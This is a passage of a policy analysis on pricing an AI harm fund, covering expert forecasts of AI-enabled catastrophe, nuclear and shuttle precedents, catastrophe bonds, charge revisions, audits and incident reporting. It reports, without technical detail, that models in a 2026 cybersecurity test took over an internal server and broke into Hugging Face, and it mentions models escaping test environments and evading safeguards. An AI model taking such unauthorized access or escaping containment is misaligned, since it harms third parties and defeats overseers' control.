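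The experts also estimated how certain changes would affect the risk. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

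Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, before the study came out.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters and experts. The median answer was still 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. If such an epidemic caused $1 trillion in damage, the first group would expect a loss of at most $50 million a year and the second at least $10 billion.

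The same people predicted the results of an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, too close to show any effect from AI. Virologists made the least accurate predictions.

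When 65 of the participants saw these results, their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the experiment with newer models found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their estimates also moved closer together, partly because they had seen each other's, so the closer agreement may not mean greater accuracy. Before they saw the results, even the 15 people who had predicted the experiment best disagreed widely about the epidemic risk, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

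Broader surveys of AI risk give an even wider range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Since 50 deaths would be enough, that figure is of little use for estimating the chance of a $100 billion loss.

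*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about catastrophes that cause more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. The experts who assessed AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance of such a catastrophe within five years, or 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

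The table converts these forecasts into yearly probabilities, assuming that the risk is the same each year.

| Survey | Event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | A human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues, middle half of answers | An epidemic of that size or one causing $1 trillion of damage | 0.005% to 1% |
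| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | About 0.02% with slow progress, 0.2% with rapid progress |
| Saeri and colleagues, average expert | A catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | About 4.6%, or 2.5% with precautions |

Some of the differences come from the definitions, because a million deaths are far more likely than 800 million. The last row is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the first and third are medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. A fund also could not add up their answers on 24 kinds of risk, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains. But definitions do not explain the 200-fold range in the second row, where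 everyone answered the same question.

The assumed size of the loss matters as much as its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI made many more science graduates able to produce viruses and helped them plan attacks, it could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It values the extra harm at about $100 billion a year, or 12,000 expected deaths, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

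### Two older disputes about small probabilities

In 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, a government laboratory estimated that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, polled experts and estimated the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

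Later estimates disagreed even more. In the 1960s one contractor, with little operating data, estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, based partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest estimate was 20 trillion times the lowest. The commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish them.

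By 2012, reactors had operated long enough for a rough check of safety studies' predictions. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Modern safety studies would have predicted about one. The difference could be bad luck, since there is an 8% chance of three or more accidents when one is expected. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the number of large releases of radioactivity. The studies implied about 0.1, but at least two occurred, which would have only about a 0.5% chance of happening if the studies were right.

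The observed rate is one large release in every 2,500 to 7,500 reactor-years. That is more than 100 times the 1957 estimate but well below the contractor's estimate of one in 500. The comparison is imperfect because the predictions were for light-water reactors and Chernobyl had a different design.

NASA's engineers and managers had a similar dispute over the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, or about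 one in every 68 flights.

These cases are a good reason to keep a high estimate even when most people give a lower one, but they don't show that the highest estimate is usually right. People remember both disputes because disasters followed, while few investigate a frightening forecast that doesn't come true. The virologists, for example, greatly overestimated what novices would achieve in the laboratory.

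### Combining four estimates

Suppose an AI accident would cause $100 billion of damage, and a government has four estimates of its yearly probability: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. It finds them equally credible. The table shows three ways to combine them.

| Method | Yearly probability | Expected loss each year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.278% | $278 million |
| Average without the highest | 0.037% | $37 million |
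| Geometric mean | 0.032% | $32 million |

Using the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers, would leave the fund short. It looks like a sensible compromise because it lies halfway between 0.01% and 0.1% on a scale where each step is a factor of ten.

For example, suppose four industries could each cause a $100 billion loss. Each of the four probabilities is correct for one industry, but nobody knows which one applies to which industry. Their combined expected loss is $1.11 billion a year. Charging each industry $278 million a year would raise that amount, but charging each $32 million would raise only 11% of it.

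The highest estimate accounts for 90% of the average. If the government reduced the lowest estimate to a tenth of its value, the expected loss would fall by only $225,000 a year. If it halved the highest estimate, the expected loss would fall by $125 million. The government should therefore spend most of its effort on deciding how seriously to take the highest estimate.

The government does not have to give every estimate the same weight. If it thought the 1% figure had a 5% chance of being right, and divided the remaining 95% equally among the other three, the expected loss would be $85 million. That is still more than double the result of ignoring the 1% figure. But the government needs a reason for the lower weight, such as a flaw in the argument or the forecaster's poor record on similar questions. Otherwise developers could cut their bill by having the highest estimate declared an outlier,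 and a campaign group could raise the bill by submitting an extreme estimate.

### Why quiet years teach so little

Experience would show only very slowly which estimates are right. The next table uses Bayes' rule to show how the $278 million average should change as experience accumulates, with more weight going to the estimates that best predicted what happened.

| Experience | Revised expected loss each year |
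|---|---|
| One year without an accident | $276 million |
| Ten years without an accident | $261 million |
| A hundred years without an accident | $143 million |
| An accident in the first year | $909 million |

Ten years without an accident lower the average by only about 6%. Even if the true probability is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. An accident-free decade is therefore almost as likely under the highest estimate as under the others, so the chance that the highest estimate is right falls only from 25% to 23%.

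A single accident is much stronger evidence. It would raise the chance that the highest estimate is right from 25% to 90%, and so more than triple the expected loss. These figures also assume that the technology stays the same. If models change every few months, a decade without an accident is even weaker evidence about the next decade.

Smaller incidents happen more often, so a fund's managers could learn from them faster, but they would also need to know how often a small incident becomes a large one. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very expensive did not clearly change. A fund's managers could not have judged how bad the next incident might be from the number of incidents alone.

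### When the average loss does not settle

The examples so far fix the loss at $100 billion, but its size is uncertain too. For many kinds of accident, very large losses are so much rarer than small ones that they add little to the average. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of a larger loss declines slowly. Using 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009, Sornette and colleagues found that the chance of a loss of at least *S* followed a simple rule:

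*P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ*

Here *C* is a constant and *μ*, the tail exponent, was about 0.7. At that value, a loss ten times as large is only one-fifth as likely. A comparison with older safety studies showed that they had underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

Chains of failures can produce this pattern. Suppose each failure makes the damage ten times worse and has a one in five chance of causing the next. Damage ten times as large is then one-fifth as likely, which gives an exponent of 0.7. An AI failure that spread from one customer to thousands might behave similarly, though nobody has enough data to estimate the exponent for such failures.

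If the exponent is 1 or less, the average loss has no limit. For example, suppose an industry has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs at least $1 billion. The table shows a fund's expected payment under two exponents, at different caps on the payment for one accident.

| Most the fund will pay | Expected payment each year, exponent 1.5 | Expected payment each year, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
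| $10 billion | $24 million | $43 million |
| $100 billion | $28 million | $109 million |
| $1 trillion | $29 million | $241 million |
| $10 trillion | $30 million | $505 million |

With an exponent of 1.5, the cost approaches $30 million and raising the cap hardly matters. With an exponent of 0.7, the cost roughly doubles each time the cap rises tenfold, and collecting more data would not produce a stable average. After ten times as many accidents, the average loss would typically be about 2.7 times as large, because the worst accident so far would be much worse.

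Real losses cannot exceed everything people own, so an average does exist. But it depends on the largest possible loss, which nobody has observed.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued more generally that uncertainty about how a system works makes extreme losses more likely, even after people learn from the available data. Suppose losses follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, a measure of spread, is equally likely to be $1 billion or $3 billion. The chance of a loss at least $6 billion above the average is about one in a billion with the narrower curve and 2.3% with the wider one, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. Almost all of that comes from the wider curve, just as most of the average came from the highest of the four estimates.

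Weitzman concluded that, under certain conditions, the expected harm from rare catastrophes is unlimited and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. He called this the dismal theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many uncertain risks. He explained in a later paper that it requires both a heavy tail and strong aversion to risk. The philosopher Corey Dethier suggests that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in government decisions.

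An AI harm fund can avoid the worst of this problem because its payouts are capped. With a cap of $100 billion, its expected cost in the table is $28 million or $109 million, which is a manageable disagreement. Victims or the government would bear any harm above the cap, so the fund should report in its accounts how much harm it does not cover.

### Asking investors for a price

If experts cannot agree on the risk, investors who stand to lose money might produce a better estimate. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money and use it to pay victims if a defined AI disaster happened. Developers would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon.

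Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year. Investors want more than that for taking a risk they don't understand well, so the coupon adds four to six times the expected loss, for a total of 10% to 14%. Past catastrophe bonds have used multiples of about two to five. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

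The result depends almost entirely on the 2%. The table repeats the calculation with expected losses ten times lower and higher.

| Expected loss each year | Coupon | Cover from $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% to 1.4% | $3.6 billion to $5 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $350 million to $500 million |
| 20% | 100% to 140% | $36 million to $50 million |

The last row would make no sense as a purchase, because developers would pay at least as much each year as they could ever receive. The first row is probably too optimistic, since few investors would lock up money in a new kind of risk for an extra 1% a year. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion loss. But developers could afford to pay much more than $10 million, which is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

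Reti and Weil hope the bonds would also reveal information about the risk. They propose an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which would raise or lower the coupon. They argue that if the bonds did not sell at a plausible price, this would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

Trout and colleagues replied in July 2026 that this would work poorly. The bonds are complicated, and AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to do a costly assessment before a bond could be sold. The bonds are also expensive because investors have to put up all the money in advance. In the cyber insurance market, the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

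Trout and colleagues have the stronger argument for now. Bonds might fail to sell because investors think a disaster is likely, because they dislike the contract's wording, or because they fear losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares collapse. A successful sale would be more useful. If investors accepted a 12% coupon, and usually wanted two to six times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself, they probably expected to lose between 1.7% and 4% a year. That range is narrow, but it would add little if investors had based it on the same surveys everyone else had read.

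The price reflects the chance of the event that triggers payment, which may differ from the chance of serious harm. A court ruling on damages would identify the right cases but take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power, would trigger payment quickly, though perhaps without anyone having suffered a loss. An index of industry-wide losses would avoid disputes about which developer was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful.

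### Four ways to choose the amount

A government can choose the size of a fund in at least four ways, each based on a different question. The table compares them for the $100 billion accident, using four credible estimates of its probability. It assumes that developers could together pay $10 billion a year for seven years after an accident.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, doubled to allow for uncertainty | A charge of $556 million a year | The cash builds up too slowly to cover an early accident |
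| The loss expected once in 200 years | Nothing, or $100 billion if the highest estimate is right | Small changes in probability can change the answer completely |
| A named scenario | $100 billion of cover | Somebody has to choose the scenario |
| The most the industry can pay | $70 billion of cover | It ignores how much harm an accident could do |

The first rule is best for setting a yearly charge. Insurers add a risk load to the expected loss because they may have underestimated that loss and because they need capital in case the accident happens early. At $556 million a year, a fund would have $5.6 billion after ten years, before interest, so it would need other money for a $100 billion accident.

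The second rule is common in insurance. European insurers, for example, have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The rule works well when there are many claims of different sizes. In this example, the average probability of 0.278% means one accident in 360 years, so a 200-year rule would require no cover, while a 500-year rule would require the full $100 billion.

Heavy tails also make the loss at a given return period more sensitive to disagreement about how often accidents happen. With a tail exponent of 0.7, two experts who disagreed tenfold about accident frequency would disagree by a factor of 27 about the size of the 200-year loss. With an exponent of 1.5, the factor would be less than five. The return-period rule is therefore least reliable for heavy-tailed risks, which matter most here.

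Named scenarios avoid the need for a precise probability. A regulator could ask what it would cost if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a region's power for two weeks, or if a widely used model failed in thousands of companies at once. Engineers and insurers could then check each step of the estimate. Trout and colleagues want insurers and governments to commission this kind of modelling. Its weakness is that the next disaster may not be among the scenarios.

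A scenario also has to specify which losses count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, but direct losses of life and property were only $56 billion of that. Much of the rest came from frightened customers and a weaker economy. A fund covering all $150 billion would need almost three times as much as one covering only direct losses.

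The advantage of the fourth rule is that the industry might actually pay. The United States has relied on it for nuclear accidents. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that Price-Anderson limits liability to the maximum insurance available, which does not limit the possible harm. The original $560 million of cover was 8% of the $7 billion in property damage that Congress had been told to expect from a major accident.

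Using three of the rules together would make sense. Named scenarios can set the target for total cover, and the industry's ability to pay can limit its share. The government must then either promise to pay the difference, which is $30 billion in the example, or openly leave it to victims. Expected loss can set the yearly charge, including a fee for any government promise. The 200-year rule is still useful for smaller losses that happen often enough to measure.

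### Agreeing when to change the estimate

Whichever rule a government uses, its first estimate will soon be out of date. Sweden's three-year reviews suit reactor work that takes decades, but AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 500-fold in three years.

Expert opinion also changes between reviews. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the panel's first and eighth surveys.

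A fund should therefore review its estimate every year and also agree in advance on events that trigger an earlier review. Useful triggers include:

- a model reaching a set score on a test of dangerous abilities
- an incident that causes more than a set amount of damage, or would have done so but for luck
- the failure of a safeguard for which the fund had reduced a developer's charge
- a large increase in the number of people or companies using a model

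Agreeing on these events early is easier than doing so after an accident, when every developer knows what the decision will cost it. Forecasts such as those from Williams and colleagues can also help the fund decide how much to raise a charge. In their survey, the forecast risk of an epidemic was five times as high if AI matched the best virologists. A fund could have written that increase into its rules before o3 reached that level.

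But an automatic increase could also be too large. The later survey by Parry and colleagues still had a median of 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the test. A safer rule would immediately raise the charge by part of the forecast increase, then give an independent panel a few months to confirm or reverse the change.

Charges should usually rise faster than they fall. As the earlier example showed, one accident can more than triple a reasonable estimate, but ten years without an accident lower it by only 6%. Charging too little is also harder to correct than charging too much, because a fund can return excess money, but an accident may bankrupt the developer that should have paid more.

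This approach overcharges developers when forecasts are noisy. Suppose the real risk stays at $300 million, but the estimate alternates between $200 million and $400 million from one year to the next. If the charge rises immediately but can fall by no more than 10% a year, it will alternate between $400 million and $360 million. Developers will pay an average of $380 million, or 27% too much.

A false alarm could be even more expensive. If the fund raised the charge from $278 million to $909 million after an incident, and investigators then found that AI had not caused it, a 10% limit on annual reductions would keep the charge too high for 12 years. Developers would overpay by about $3.2 billion. Large developers might be able to afford this, but smaller ones might close or move abroad, and some might cut their spending on safety research.

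The fund can avoid much of this cost by considering why the risk estimate has fallen. If the only evidence is several years without an incident, the fund should lower the charge slowly. If the fund had raised the charge by mistake, it should reverse the increase immediately and refund the excess with interest.

Independent proof of a better safeguard should also lead to a quick reduction in the required amount. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the two safeguards together reduced the risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. But AI developers control only one of them, because the other depends on companies that sell synthetic DNA. The fund should therefore credit a developer only for the risk reduction that its own safeguards achieve.

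## Getting pricing information from AI developers

A fund that charges AI developers according to risk needs detailed information about each one, and the developers hold most of it. Reactor owners have a similar information advantage when they estimate their own decommissioning costs. But a nuclear regulator at least knows which reactors exist, whereas an outsider may not know that a developer has trained a new model.

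### What the fund would ask for

| Information | Why it affects the price | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | They limit how much damage a model could do | The developer, and outside testers once a model is public |
| Safeguards | They affect how likely the damage is | The developer, though outsiders can try to break those on public models |
| Incidents | They show how often harm happens | Developers, customers and victims, who each see a part |
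| Near misses | They show how often harm almost happens | Usually only the developer |
| Usage | It shows how many people one fault could reach | The developer knows how much customers use a model, and customers know what for |

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a few developers hold most of the usage data. In the same report, they recommend that insurers use test scores instead of claims records, which go out of date quickly when models change every few months.

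A fund could require a developer to share what it knows, but this would not help where the developer lacks the information too. Two cases from 2026 show how much a developer can know that outsiders don't, and how much it can fail to know itself.

### What Anthropic knew and did not publish

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

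This matters to a fund because faster progress makes every risk estimate go out of date sooner. But the public cannot check the finding, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

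The company had also published its own report in August, in which it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

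METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's August statement understated the acceleration, but 1.97 is less than two, so a fund could hardly have fined the company for it. The fund could instead raise its charge gradually rather than all at once at a threshold. If the charge rose by $100 million once the factor reached two, a developer that reported 1.9 instead of 2 would save $100 million. If the charge rose steadily by $100 million per point, the same understatement would save the developer only $10 million.

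Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious users, and other details, such as how much computing power it uses, because they are commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because a safety report that speeds up every rival could increase the risk it describes.

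A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full assessment. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused but acknowledged that the redactions make "it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026)). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026)).

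Byrne's distinction would also suit a fund. The fund needs accurate information to set a charge, but the public needs to see only the charge, the method and perhaps a summary. The fund's staff could read the rest under a duty of confidentiality, as bank supervisors do. The fund would need strong security and a rule against staff joining rival developers soon after they leave.

### What nobody knew

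Complete disclosure would not have given METR a precise answer. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its team, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but that is a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve.

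People outside the company had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. A fund that relied on public information would therefore have underestimated the change, while one with full access would still have had a wide range of estimates.

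The July breach of Hugging Face is a clearer case of a developer not knowing its own risk. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff link it to a cybersecurity test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that the models have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
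| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took a week after the break-in ended to recognise that its own models had carried it out. If a fund had asked on 15 July whether the company had caused any outside harm, an honest employee would have answered no. A less capable victim might never have noticed the attack.

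The June and July alerts were different because OpenAI had the information but its leaders did not grasp its importance. The public learned of the earlier breach of OpenAI's own systems on 5 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also stressed that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that the main model was a prototype it did not plan to release.

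A fund that had received the June alert might not have understood it any better. But if developers had to report such events, the fund could compare them across companies and notice when models kept escaping from tests. It could also charge more to developers that take a long time to detect their own incidents, since slow detection is itself a risk.

### What a false report is worth

When charges depend on risk, a developer can save money by making its models look safer than they are. Suppose a false report would save it $200 million, and the fund would discover the deception one time in five. Because the developer would pay the penalty only a fifth of the time, the penalty, including repayment of the $200 million, would have to exceed $1 billion for a false report to lose money on average.

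The penalty also deters lying only if the developer can pay it. If the developer could lose only $300 million, the expected penalty would be $60 million and it would still gain $140 million by lying. The fund may also discover the lie only after an accident, when victims and creditors are already claiming everything the developer owns, so the penalty may be as hard to collect as the damages.

The solution is to take a deposit before granting the discount and hold the deposit in a trust that the developer's other creditors can't reach, like the cash some mining companies set aside. The table shows how large the deposit would have to be and what it would cost the developer each year if the money earned 4 percentage points less than it could elsewhere.

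| Chance that the fund discovers the lie | Deposit needed for a $200 million discount | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $4 billion | $160 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1 billion | $40 million |
| 1 in 2 | $400 million | $16 million |

An honest developer would still want the discount in all three cases, but claiming it would cost much less with better detection. Raising the chance of discovering deception from one in five to one in two would save the developer $24 million a year, which could pay for a lot of auditing. Rewards for employees who report deception might raise the chance further. The deposit should also shrink with the discount, so that a small company claiming a $10 million discount would deposit $50 million instead of $1 billion.

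Large penalties also put honest developers at risk. If there were a 2% chance each year that the fund wrongly found a developer guilty, a $1 billion penalty would cost that developer an expected $20 million a year. The fund should therefore punish only false or missing records, such as a deleted test result or an unreported break-in. If it also punished forecasts that turned out to be wrong, developers would stop making useful ones.

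### Audits with access to internal data

An auditor can compare a developer's public statements with its records, as METR did, and can also judge the developer's argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to provide much evidence.

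The quality of an audit depends heavily on access. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It could also test the model for ten business days. METR did the work without pay and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it (METR (2026)). In the later study of acceleration, METR controlled its own conclusions, but it did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

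Anthropic went further in October, announcing that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially. These are good rules, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them.

Other developers have promised audits too. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* added that the White House was considering making it binding.

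In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards. The auditors are meant to monitor model safety, but the companies and the White House have disclosed little about what records the auditors can demand, what they must publish, or what happens if a company fails an audit.

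Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the accord a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter accreditation rules. But her question is fair, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI harm fund could likewise choose the auditors and pay them from developers'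 contributions. But there are few qualified AI evaluators, so it would be harder to assign them at random or find others to recheck their work.

### Mandatory incident reports

An incident report describes a specific event soon after it happens, while an audit may come months later. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, much as American securities rules require public companies to disclose serious cyberattacks. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

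British politicians have asked for similar information. In September 2026, a committee chair asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (House of Commons (2026)). Another committee planned to ask developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behavior, evaded safeguards and signs that human control was failing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

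Reporting deadlines usually run from the day the company discovers an incident. OpenAI told the public one day after connecting its models to the attack, so it would have met almost any such deadline, even though the break-in had ended eight days earlier. A rule limited to severe harm would also not have covered the June alert. The fund should therefore also require reports of near misses, such as any case where a model gets out of a test environment, and ask both when the event began and when the company noticed it.

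Companies may also search less thoroughly for problems if they have to report what they find. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which gives them less reason to hide mistakes. An AI harm fund could promise not to raise a developer's charge for a near miss reported within a week, but to raise it sharply if an auditor finds one the developer concealed.

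### A high charge that falls with disclosure

The fund could set a high default charge and lower it for developers that prove they are safer, instead of demanding information. Suppose four developers cause expected harm of $100 million, $200 million, $300 million and $400 million a year, but the fund doesn't know which is which. If it charges each of them $400 million unless they prove otherwise, the safest saves $300 million by opening its records, and the next two save $200 million and $100 million. Only the riskiest saves nothing, so the fund can infer that the developer that keeps its records closed is the riskiest.

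In practice, disclosure has a cost. If each developer expected to lose $150 million in secrets by opening its records, the third would save only $100 million by disclosing, so it would stay silent too. The fund could then no longer tell it apart from the fourth. Confidential audits help because they lower this cost.

Starting every developer at the high charge also removes a disadvantage of being open. Much of the public evidence about accelerating research concerns Anthropic because it gave METR access. A fund that raised charges only when it found something worrying would penalize that decision, while a rival that refused access would keep a lower charge. With a high starting charge, the rival would keep paying the high rate, while a developer that gave access could qualify for a lower one.

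However, the high charge must have a defensible basis. The fund could base it on the upper end of credible risk estimates, but developers would probably challenge it in court or lobby to lower it. A small developer might also pay too much because it could not afford an audit, so the fund could pay for small companies' audits.

### Letting developers choose their retention

Developers can also reveal what they believe about their risk by choosing between contracts. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion. A safer developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a riskier developer has a 4% chance. The fund offers both the same two contracts. The last two columns show each developer's charge plus its expected payments after an accident.

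| Contract | Yearly charge | Developer pays after an accident | Expected yearly cost at 1% risk | Expected yearly cost at 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $40 million | Nothing | $40 million | $40 million |
| Large retention | $8 million | First $900 million | $17 million | $44 million |

The safer developer chooses the large retention and the riskier one chooses full cover, so the fund can tell them apart without seeing any secrets. The safer developer pays somewhat more than its expected harm of $10 million, but much less than it would under full cover.

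This works only if the developer can pay the retention. If the riskier developer could lose no more than $200 million, the second contract would cost it an expected $16 million, and it would choose that one. The contract meant for safe developers would then attract judgment-proof ones. To prevent this, the fund would have to demand collateral for the whole $900 million, which would exclude some small developers that are safe.

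Developers also have to know their own risk for their choice of retention to reveal it. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. An overconfident developer would choose the large retention because it believed it was safe. The collateral would still protect victims, but the fund would wrongly conclude that the developer was low-risk. Full cover creates moral hazard, so the fund should require at least a modest retention from every developer.

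### Raising the charge after a loss

Actual losses are harder to manipulate than promises or test scores, so many insurers charge more after a claim. For catastrophic accidents, claims come too late to guide pricing, since a single loss may bankrupt the developer. Smaller incidents provide more data, but using them to tell safe developers from unsafe ones takes time.

Suppose one developer averages two serious incidents a year and another averages four. If incidents happen independently, the safer developer has a 27% chance of having at least as many as the other in a given year. Over five years the chance falls to about 4%, but by then both companies will have replaced their models many times. The fund should therefore adjust charges only gradually for small losses. It also needs auditors to check for missing reports, because tying charges to losses gives every developer a reason to hide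 incidents or settle quietly with victims.

### A mutual for developers

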